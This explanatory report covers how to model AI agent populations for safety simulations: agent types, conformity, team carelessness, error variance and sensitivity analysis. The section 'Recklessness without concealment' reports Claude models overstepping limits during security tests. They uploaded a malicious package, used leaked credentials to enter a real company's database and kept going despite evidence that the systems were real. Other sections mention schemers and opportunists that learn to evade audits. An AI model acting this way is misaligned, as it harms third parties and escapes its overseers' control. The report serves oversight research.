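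The researchers also added stubborn agents that never change their view, which makes them scripted types. According to the equations, about 15 stubborn opponents would be enough to turn a group of 50 agents with *b* = 2 and *h* = 0.1 against its favoured view, and the group would keep the new view after they left. About six stubborn supporters of the original view could then turn it back. The actual thresholds varied greatly between topics. With Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed a group's view on a question about gender, but 225 could not do so on renewable energy.

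These agents fail the test of stable behaviour because they act differently in a new group, but the curve hardly changes, so a modeller could treat the curve as the type. However, *h* differs for each topic, and both *h* and *b* shift somewhat with the wording of the question and the size of the group. A type defined this way would therefore need a long list of leanings.

The set-up also favours conformity. Agents saw a list of names and views but no arguments, had no memory of their own earlier choice, and answered with little or no reasoning. Agents that could discuss the question might follow the majority either less or more.

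### Is carelessness a property of the agent?

In the population of 100, a careless agent makes a mistake in one task out of ten, whoever it works with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that is careful when working alone is also careful in a team.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which one to miss.

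The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all on the same model, and repeated each arrangement about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the percentage of cases caught was 59 points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

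This ranking partly reversed in a second task, where agents built a news recommender meant to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. The two tasks use different safety scores, so 59 and 3 aren't directly comparable. But a modeller who used the sepsis results to predict which model becomes careless in teams would have picked the wrong one for the recommender.

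Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none takes charge of the whole. They had a language model read the transcripts of the sepsis task and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all of these less often than single agents, even though each team had nine agents who could do them.

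Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for differences in testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points, so these behaviours account for 84% of it. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because they weren't randomly assigned. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably work, and neither did having agents review one another's code.

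Changing the job descriptions improved these teams, but it would have no effect on an agent scripted to be careless. "Careless" may also be the wrong word for agents that stay within their assignment, because developers train them to follow instructions closely and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' files uninvited can cause harm too. The experiment covered only Claude models, and other companies' models may divide responsibility differently.

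### Systematic and random errors

Two agents with the same error rate can need different remedies. Suppose one agent fails the same 10 tasks out of 100 every time it attempts them, while another has an independent 10% chance of failing each time it attempts any task. If each agent attempts every task three times and takes the majority answer, the first still fails 10% of tasks, but the second fails only 2.8% on average.

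Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference by running the same model on the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between an agent's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the agent with a 10% chance of failing has an average of 0.9 on every task. Its squared bias is 0.1², or 0.01, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Variance therefore makes up 90% of its error, compared with none of the error for the agent that always fails the same tasks.

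The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The random share of the error grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions take longer. But even on a single question, attempts with longer reasoning were more random than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less random than smaller ones on easy questions but, if anything, more random on the hardest.

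The careless type in the example population makes purely random slips at the same rate in every task. A real model's mistakes may instead be mostly systematic in short tasks and mostly random in long ones. A single observation also provides less information about an agent whose behaviour varies from one attempt to the next.

Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will look more like an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, simulations should pay more attention to careless agents and less to schemers. But their main results come from tasks with known right answers, where they saw little conflict between what developers rewarded and what developers wanted. They warn that a badly chosen training goal could make systematic error dominate. All the frontier models they tested date from 2025.

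### Recklessness without concealment

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model was asked to find a secret on a fictional company's system and was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all of this was a simulation.

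None of the usual labels (honest, opportunist or schemer) fits the agent. An honest agent would not have broken in. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide the evidence, which counts against both a schemer and an opportunist, since an opportunist weighs a gain against the risk of getting caught.

Carelessness seems a closer description, but the mistakes weren't random. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said this of about 1% of the evidence. Nearly all its errors favored continuing the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness.

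The researchers then replayed parts of the transcripts with small changes. Hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention the possibility but didn't stop the model. A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop the upload to the real repository. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came right before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. If the model has a type, it is not very stable, because the model's behavior depends on how recently someone repeated the rules.

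Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise gave it permission. Further evidence that the company was real only lowered its rate of engagement from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was forbidden lowered the rate to 23%, and in almost all of those remaining cases it read data without changing anything.

An internal research model attacked outside systems but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original transcript alone might mislead an observer into thinking that the model respects limits once it sees them. If every further ten actions carry a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, the model has a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If some runs have a stable tendency to continue, those runs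 may never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth, so a modeller would have to choose between them.

The replays also test whether a model behaves consistently across situations. The researchers placed other models at the moment before a harmful action in three of the incidents and recorded how often they held back on the next turn. Claude Mythos 5.1 held back in roughly 75% to 85% of replays in each incident. Claude Opus 5 held back every time in the Mythos 5 incident, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 incident and almost never in the research model incident. Mythos 5.1 therefore looks like a member of a stable type, and Opus 5 does not. However, both models were continuing another model's work for a single turn, and they may behave differently when they do a task from the start.

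A modeller could add a reckless type that keeps going unless someone clearly tells it to stop. Like a simulated schemer, it would need a detailed rule for when it changes course. It would also have its own remedies, such as a permitted way to abandon an impossible task. In every replay where the researchers gave the internal model this option, it gave up within four turns of finding its target gone.

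These are extreme cases. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity. The cases are useful mainly because the researchers could replay them and see how much a model's apparent type depended on a few lines of text.

### Traits on a continuous scale

Researchers can also measure dispositions inside a model instead of inferring them from its actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers internally, and a persona vector is a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to one personality trait. Researchers can find this direction automatically from a plain-language description of the trait.

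The researchers score a trait by measuring how far the model's internal state at the end of a prompt points along the trait's vector. This score predicts how strongly the model will show the trait in its next response. They can also weaken the trait without retraining the model, by subtracting some of the vector from the internal state while the model runs.

The score is continuous, so an agent can be slightly or strongly inclined towards a trait. Agents could still belong to distinct types if their scores fall into separate clusters, just as the continuous investment levels in the evolutionary model split into high and low. Researchers would have to measure many agents to find out.

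The score also depends on both the model and the prompt. If scores varied more across prompts for the same model than across models for the same prompt, the situation would predict behaviour better than the type. A modeller could then draw a new score for each agent on every task, around an average for its model.

### A hundred copies of one model

If 100 agents each have a 10% chance of being bad, they are much more likely to go bad together when they all share one model. Populations can also run on a few different models. The table shows the chance that more than half of the 100 agents are bad, assuming that copies of one model are all good or all bad and that different models are independent.

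| Different models | Copies of each | Chance of a bad majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 50 | 1% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.015% |
| 100 | 1 | Less than 1 in 10²⁴ |

A simulation that draws each agent's type separately describes only the case in the last row, even if the agents it is meant to represent all run on the same model.

Real populations lie between these rows because different models share leanings as well as mistakes. In the conformity experiments, most pairs of models leaned the same way on the same topics, and models from the same family agreed most. Adding a second model from the same family may therefore reduce the risk by less than the table suggests.

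Copies of one model don't behave identically either, as the three Gemini agents in the mixed town showed. Suppose a model has a 12.5% chance of a hidden flaw, and each copy of a flawed model has an 80% chance of going bad. Every agent still has a 10% chance of being bad, but the chance of a bad majority is now 12.5%, compared with 10% for identical copies. If the chance of a flaw is instead 25%, and each copy of a flawed model has a 40% chance of going bad, each agent's risk is again 10%, but the chance of a bad majority is only about 0.4%. A modeller therefore needs to know how a flaw is distributed across copies, which tests of a single copy can't show.

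Agents can also become correlated by watching one another. If 50 agents each pick a view 60% of the time and choose independently, support for the view falls below 40% in only about one group in a thousand. If they instead see one another's choices and follow the conformity curve with *b* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, a group that starts out opposed can stay 96.5% opposed.

An overseer might try to guard against mistakes by asking many copies the same question and taking a majority vote. Hägele and colleagues tested a similar method by averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. Voting can therefore remove errors that each copy makes at random. But if the copies share a systematic error, most of them will vote for the same wrong answer, and the overseer may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

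## How can a simulation be tested for dependence on its types?

Researchers seldom know enough about real AI agents to be sure of a typology, but they can check whether a conclusion holds under a different one. Sensitivity analysis systematically varies a model's inputs to see which ones its outputs depend on. Most sensitivity analyses vary numbers, such as an audit rate. To test a typology, a modeller also has to vary how the model is built, for example by replacing three types with a continuous range. A result that depends on such choices is called structurally sensitive.

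Few modellers run this kind of test. In *Incorporating land markets in agent-based models*, Huang, Robinson and colleagues (2012) examined 47 land-use models and found tests of the effect of differences between agents in only six.

### One suburb, five populations

Brown and Robinson ran such a test on a model of urban sprawl in *Effects of heterogeneity in residential preferences on an agent-based model* (2006). Households choose where to live according to how much they value nearby jobs and services, attractive scenery and similar neighbours. In *SOME-REP*, the University of Waterloo's teaching version of the model, each household considers 15 random locations out of 5,625. A home counts as sprawl if it is more than 31 cells from the first service centre.

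A survey in southeastern Michigan had found seven groups of residents with similar preferences. Brown and Robinson used the survey to fill the same model in different ways:

| Population | Separate groups? | Spread within the population or group? |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, ignoring the survey | No | Yes |
| One average household, copied | No | No |
| One bell curve for everyone | No | Yes |
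| Seven average households, copied | Yes | No |
| Seven bell curves | Yes | Yes |

Differences between households significantly affected how far development sprawled and how tightly it clustered. Zhang and Robinson (2021) rebuilt the model in *Replication of an agent-based model using the Replication Standard* and corrected some problems in the original. Their version qualitatively supported the earlier results.

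Safety modellers could copy this design because it separates the effect of grouping agents into types from the effect of variation among agents of the same type. Comparing the seven average households with the seven bell curves isolates the effect of variation within types, while comparing one bell curve with seven isolates the effect of grouping. A modeller who compared only one average household with seven would learn that differences matter, but not whether seven types capture enough of them. Marketing researchers face the same problem with customer segments. Chen et al. (2017) point out in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that a model with uniform segments leaves out all the variation within each one.

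The effect of variation among agents can also depend on the simulation's rules. Huang and colleagues simulated a land market in which buyers could differ in their budgets or in how much they valued open space. The table shows how many parcels the buyers developed.

| Market rules | Identical buyers | Preferences vary | Budgets vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget limits or bidding | 400 | 400 | 400 |
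| Budget limits | 160 | 281 | 238 |
| Budget limits and competitive bidding | 161 | 233 | 252 |

Varied preferences raised total development by 76% when buyers had budget limits, but had no effect on it when they didn't. A modeller who tested the typology only without budget limits would have concluded that identical buyers were good enough for predicting the amount of development, and been badly wrong about a market with limits. The trait that matters also depends on the outcome. In the full study, *Effects of agent heterogeneity in the presence of a land-market* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2013), differences in budgets mainly affected social and economic results, while differences in preferences mainly affected where development took place.

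Tax researchers have instead tested the rule that one type follows. Hokamp and Pickhardt's 2010 model has the same four types of taxpayer as Pickhardt and Seibold's, but its selfish taxpayers weigh the gain from evasion against the risk. The two models can produce nearly the same evasion curve when tax policy is constant. To learn whether they are interchangeable for comparing policies, a researcher would have to raise the audit rate in both and check whether evasion falls by the same amount.

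### Steps or slopes?

The best-known dispute about structural sensitivity concerns Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In one version, a household tries to move if fewer than half its neighbours belong to its own group. Cities become segregated even though every household would accept a mixed neighbourhood. The preference is a step function, since any share below 50% is unacceptable and all shares from 50% to 100% are equally good.

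In 2006, the sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare replaced the households' stepped preferences with gradual ones, so that each additional neighbour from a household's own group made a location slightly more attractive. Segregation largely disappeared, and they concluded that high segregation required stepped preferences.

Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, could not reproduce this result. They wrote the program twice, with different programmers and languages, and both versions produced segregation with sloped preferences unless households chose almost at random. Bruch and Mare (2008), in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, acknowledged an error in their code and published corrected simulations.

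Much of the dispute concerns β, a number that sets how much a household's choice of location depends on its preferences rather than chance. The probability that a household picks a location is proportional to e^(β × attractiveness). At β = 0, the household picks at random, and at β = 55 it almost always picks one of the best locations. The 2006 article showed detailed results for sloped preferences only at β = 1. At that value, a household with stepped preferences, choosing among equal numbers of good and bad locations, picks a bad one 27% of the time.

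A simplified city with two neighbourhoods shows why β matters. Each group starts out entirely in its own neighbourhood. If a share *m* of each group lives there now, the share in the next round is:

- with sloped preferences, 1 / (1 + e^(−β(2*m* − 1)))
- with stepped preferences, 1 / (1 + e^(−β)), as long as *m* is above one half

Repeating the calculation until the shares stop changing gives these results:

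| β | Share in own neighbourhood, sloped | Share in own neighbourhood, stepped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

With a slope, each household that moves to the other neighbourhood by chance makes that neighbourhood slightly more attractive to the rest of its group. If β is 2 or less, these moves add up until the groups are evenly mixed. With a step, a few newcomers don't change how attractive the neighbourhood is. The choice between step and slope therefore determines the outcome at β = 1 but hardly matters at β = 5.

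In the full model, van de Rijt and colleagues found that varying the shape of preferences changed a segregation index, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.11 to 0.17 after a million iterations. Raising β from 1 to 55 changed it by 0.25 with step preferences and by 0.53 with sloped ones. Bruch and Mare replied that comparing the two effects is misleading because each depends on the other. They also showed that one of their critics' results depended on the length of the run. At β = 55, sloped preferences had produced more segregation than step preferences after a million iterations, but the gap shrank steadily in longer runs because sloped preferences had only produced segregation faster.

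The two teams also disagreed about households that prefer mixed neighbourhoods. Van de Rijt and colleagues found that such households could still segregate if their preference peaked sharply at an even mix, but not if they were equally happy with a wide range of mixes. Bruch and Mare objected that a sharp peak makes integration fragile, since a single arrival upsets an even balance. Black residents surveyed in Detroit had much flatter preferences, and segregation would be very low if everyone shared them. Sloped preferences can therefore lead to either segregation or integration, so a modeller who replaces types with a continuous range should try more than one shape of preference.

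### Four ways to vary the numbers

Standard sensitivity analysis can't replace a step with a slope, but it can find out which numbers matter and how they interact. The population of 70 honest, 20 opportunistic and 10 careless agents can illustrate the main methods. With the original gain of 1 unit and fine of 5, expected violations per round are:

violations = 0.1 × number of opportunists (if audits are below 20%) + 10 × slip rate

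Suppose the modeller is unsure about three inputs. The audit rate could be from 0 to 40%, the number of opportunists from 0 to 40, and the careless agents' slip rate from 0 to 20%.

**One-at-a-time variation** changes one input and keeps the rest at their usual values. It needs few runs and is easy to interpret, but it explores only the area around one starting point. Raising the audit rate from 10% to 15% has no effect on violations, so the modeller might conclude that audits don't matter. With a starting audit rate of 30%, the number of opportunists seems not to matter, because the audits deter all of them.

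*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster way to get this local information, using a single run to calculate how the output responds to a tiny change in each parameter. This could save a lot of computation in a large model, but it has the same limitation, because at an audit rate of 10% a tiny change in audits has no effect.

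**Morris screening** varies one input at a time, and repeats this from many random starting points. If an input never has much effect, the modeller can ignore it. If its effect varies widely between starting points, it has a threshold or interacts with another input. The method doesn't distinguish between these two explanations or measure how much of the variation in the results comes from each input.

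**Latin hypercube sampling** varies all the inputs at once. For 100 evaluations, it divides each input's range into 100 equal slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different inputs at random. This covers each range evenly with relatively few evaluations. The method only chooses the settings, so the modeller still has to analyse the results. A simple correlation could miss an input whose effect rises and then falls.

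**Sobol indices** divide the variance of the output among the inputs. In the example, the audit rate alone accounts for half of the variance, and the number of opportunists and the slip rate account for one sixth each. The remaining sixth comes from the interaction between audits and opportunists, because extra opportunists matter only when audits are too rare to deter them. These shares depend on the range the modeller chose for each input. If the audit rate ranged only from 0 to 15%, its share would be zero.

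Sobol analysis requires many simulation runs. The modeller usually draws two separate samples of *N* settings, then makes a hybrid sample for each of the *d* inputs by copying that input's values from one sample into the other. This takes *N*(*d* + 2) evaluations. With five inputs and *N* = 1,000, that is 7,000 evaluations, or 35,000 runs with five random seeds for each.

| Method, with five inputs | Evaluations | Runs with five seeds |
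|---|---|---|
| One at a time, five values per input | 21 | 105 |
| Morris screening, 20 starting points | 120 | 600 |
| Latin hypercube, 200 settings | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sobol indices, *N* = 1,000 | 7,000 | 35,000 |

Five seeds may not be enough. A modeller can check this with consistency analysis, which Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019) describe in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*. The modeller runs the same settings many times, divides the results into sets, and makes the sets larger until they look alike. To compare two sets, the modeller calculates the chance that a random result from one is higher than a random result from the other, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and by convention a value above 0.64 or below 0.36 means a large difference.

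If ties are rare, two sets of five runs from the same simulation will show a "large" difference about 42% of the time. With 300 runs in each set, this would almost never happen. A modeller who compares two similar policies with five runs each could therefore easily mistake random variation for a difference between them.

### What a parameter sweep can't find

All four methods explore only the settings the program already has. A simulation with three types will never include a fourth, even after 35,000 runs. If the opportunists are scripted, a Sobol analysis will correctly show that fines explain none of the variance, but only because the script doesn't use fines as an input. SWARM's check on the weights in its score had the same limitation, since it left the archetypes unchanged.

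A sweep can produce the right average while misrepresenting the population. Suppose the modeller gives all 20 opportunists the same gain from violating and varies it evenly from 0 to 2 units across runs. With 10% audits, the expected fine is 0.5, so all 20 violate in the three quarters of runs where the gain is higher than that, and none violate in the rest. The average is 15 violators, the same as in a population whose gains range evenly from 0 to 2, but no run in the sweep has 15 violators. If agents copied their neighbours, a population with 15 violators in every run could develop very differently from one in which either all 20 agents violate or none do.

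One solution is to make the structure an input and vary it. *Space Matters* (Raimbault, Cottineau and colleagues, 2018) does this for the map on which a simulation starts. Modellers often spread agents evenly over a grid, although real cities have dense centres and sparse suburbs. Raimbault and colleagues wrote a program that generates population maps from a few settings, such as how strongly dense areas attract newcomers. They ran Schelling's model and Sugarscape, a classic model of inequality, on about 50 maps each. The starting map significantly affected both models, sometimes more than changing their parameters did.

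A safety modeller could write a similar generator for populations. Its settings would include the number of types, the spread within each type, the rate of switching and the correlation between agents. The modeller could then use the standard methods to vary these settings along with the audit rate and the fine.

### A step-by-step test

Before testing a typology, the modeller should choose the policies to compare and the measure of success. The test then has seven steps:

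1. Double the number of types by splitting each one in two, and repeat until the result settles.
2. Add within-type spread by giving each agent its own values at the start of a run.
3. Vary the mix of types.
4. Let agents switch type during a run.
5. Let agents respond to the rules, or learn to get around them.
6. Correlate the agents' types, as if they shared an underlying model.
7. After each change, check whether the policies still rank in the same order.

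In step 2, each agent should keep its values for the whole run, which is different from adding random noise to every decision. Van de Rijt and colleagues make this point about the segregation model. A household that moved to be near a good school would want to stay, but one that moved by mistake is likely to move again. Similarly, a bold opportunist is bold in every round, not just in one where it miscalculates.

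The last step is the most likely to be skipped. Changing the agent types will nearly always change the number of violations, but this matters to an overseer only if it changes which policy to choose or whether any policy is good enough.

### Testing the example population

In the example population, the overseer can either raise audits from 10% to 30% of tasks, or keep them at 10% and provide a tool that halves slips. Suppose the two remedies cost the same. The table shows expected violations per round as the population changes.

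| Population | Audits of 10% | Audits of 30% | Audits of 10%, plus the tool | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 70/20/10 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | Audits |
| Two kinds of opportunist | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Tool |
| Four kinds of opportunist | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| Eight kinds of opportunist | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Audits |
| Every opportunist has its own gain | 2.21 | 1.45 | 1.71 | Audits |
| 10 opportunists and 20 careless agents | 3 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
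| Honest agents turn opportunistic | 7.45 | 1 | 6.95 | Audits |
| Honest agents turn careless | 7.45 | 5.45 | 4.73 | Tool |
| Scripted opportunists | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | Tool |
| All agents share one model | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | Audits |

**Number of types and spread.** The rows with several kinds of opportunist use the long-tailed gains from the earlier auditing example, which average 1 unit. Splitting the opportunists into a timid half and a bold half gives average gains of 0.31 and 1.69. A 10% audit rate deters the timid half, but even a 30% rate doesn't deter the bold half, so tripling the audits has no effect and the tool works better. With eight kinds, tripling the audits works better again, and the figures are close to those for a population in which every opportunist has its own gain.

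A modeller who doubled the number of types once would have replaced the right ranking with the wrong one. With so few agents, it is simpler to give each opportunist its own gain from the start. For counting violations, a single careless type is enough.

**Mix.** Tripling the audits prevents 0.1 violations per opportunist, and the tool prevents 0.05 per careless agent. Audits therefore prevent more violations as long as there are more than half as many opportunists as careless agents. The original population has twice as many opportunists as careless agents, so a modest error in the mix wouldn't change the ranking.

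The two rows with switching show the population after 50 periods, with each honest agent having a 2% chance of changing type in each period. If honest agents become opportunists, the case for audits gets much stronger, but if they become careless, the tool is better from period 28 onwards. The ranking of remedies depends on what agents change into, so knowing how often they change is not enough to choose one.

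**Response to rules.** If the opportunists follow scripts, audits have no effect on them and the tool prevents more violations. Opportunists that learn are harder to deter than the original ones, but the ranking may not change. Suppose auditors can check only some kinds of task and the opportunists learn to cheat only on the others. If auditors can check half of all tasks, increased auditing still prevents one violation per round, while the tool prevents half a violation. The ranking changes only if auditors can check less than a quarter of tasks.

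The agents' types may be correlated. Suppose all 100 agents share one model, with a 70% chance that they are all honest, a 20% chance that they are all opportunists and a 10% chance that they are all careless. The averages and the ranking stay the same. But if the overseer requires expected violations to be at most five per round in 95% of populations, both remedies pass with the original population and fail when the agents share a model. The chance of a population with ten violations per round is then 10% with higher audits and 20% with the tool.

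As in ordinary sensitivity analysis, changing one thing at a time can miss the combined effect of several changes. With identical opportunists, the tool becomes a better remedy than audits only if there are more than 40 careless agents. If the opportunists' gains have a long tail, 16 careless agents are enough. Audits remain the better remedy if only the gains are changed, or only the number of careless agents is changed to 16. A population generator would find the combination by varying both at once.

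### When prompts define the types

Some simulations use language models as agents and assign types through prompts, so the wording of a prompt is part of how the types are defined. In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) tested how much wording matters in a simulated epidemic. Each of 100 agents had a name, an age, a job and a set of personality traits. Every day, ChatGPT read each agent's description and news of the virus, then decided whether the agent should stay at home.

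Williams and Hosseinichimeh changed one detail at a time, ran each version five times and compared how many agents went out at the same level of infection.

| Change to the prompt | Change in the share of agents going out |
|---|---|
| Agent "is aware of" the virus instead of "knows about" it | No significant change |
| Agent "learns" about the virus instead of "knows" about it | 10 points lower |
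| Agent works despite having enough savings | 9 points higher |
| All agents have women's names | No significant change |
| All agents are called Jose or Maria | No significant change |

The savings result surprised the researchers, who had expected agents with savings to stay at home more. They suggest that ChatGPT may have treated people who work without needing the money as enjoying their jobs. The extra sentence made almost no difference when there were no new infections, but it raised the share of agents going out by about 14 percentage points when 4% of the population caught the virus in a day. A modeller who tested the prompt only with no new infections would have missed this effect.

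In every version, agents still went out less as infections rose, so the general pattern was robust. The test of synonyms is weaker evidence because it covered only one pair of very similar phrases. The results may also apply only to the version of ChatGPT the researchers used.

A modeller might tell some agents to "follow the rules" and others to "look after your own interests". If the second group broke rules 10 percentage points more often, the difference could come from the type or from the wording. Replacing "knows" with "learns" had an effect of that size. Writing several prompts for each type would help separate the effects of type and wording. If violation rates vary as much between prompts for the same type as between types, the labels don't describe stable differences in behaviour.

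Running every prompt under every policy can be expensive. Williams and Hosseinichimeh report that one run of 100 agents over 50 steps cost about $2 at June 2023 prices and could take more than two hours. At those rates, a Sobol analysis with 35,000 runs would cost $70,000 and take about eight years if done one run at a time. A modeller could instead use scripted agents to find the settings where the ranking of policies is close, then test only those settings with language models.

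Different prompts don't guarantee different behaviour. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, distinguish the variety a modeller puts into the prompts from the variety in the agents' actions. They argue that language models tend to act like an "average persona". In a game where players choose numbers, for example, GPT-4 reproduced people's most popular choices (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulations. Fewer than half included a measure of how much behaviour varied, and most of those showed less variation than there is among people.

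Wu and colleagues propose that researchers match their checks to the research question. A simulation may not need much variety among its agents if researchers are studying only average behaviour or whether a stable outcome exists, but it usually does if they are studying how a group reaches an outcome or how results differ across its members. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the variance of behaviour as well as the mean, and limiting claims to broad group patterns if the variance is too low. They also question the value of simulating very similar agents, since the result can often be calculated without a simulation.

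Wu and colleagues use human behaviour as the standard because the simulations they reviewed represent people. For a safety simulation that represents AI agents, the modeller should instead compare the spread of behaviour in the simulation with the spread among those agents. If a company plans to deploy 100 copies of one model, 100 simulated copies that behave alike may be realistic, and adding human variety would make the simulation less accurate. If the agents will come from several companies, 100 copies of one model with different prompts could vary too little.
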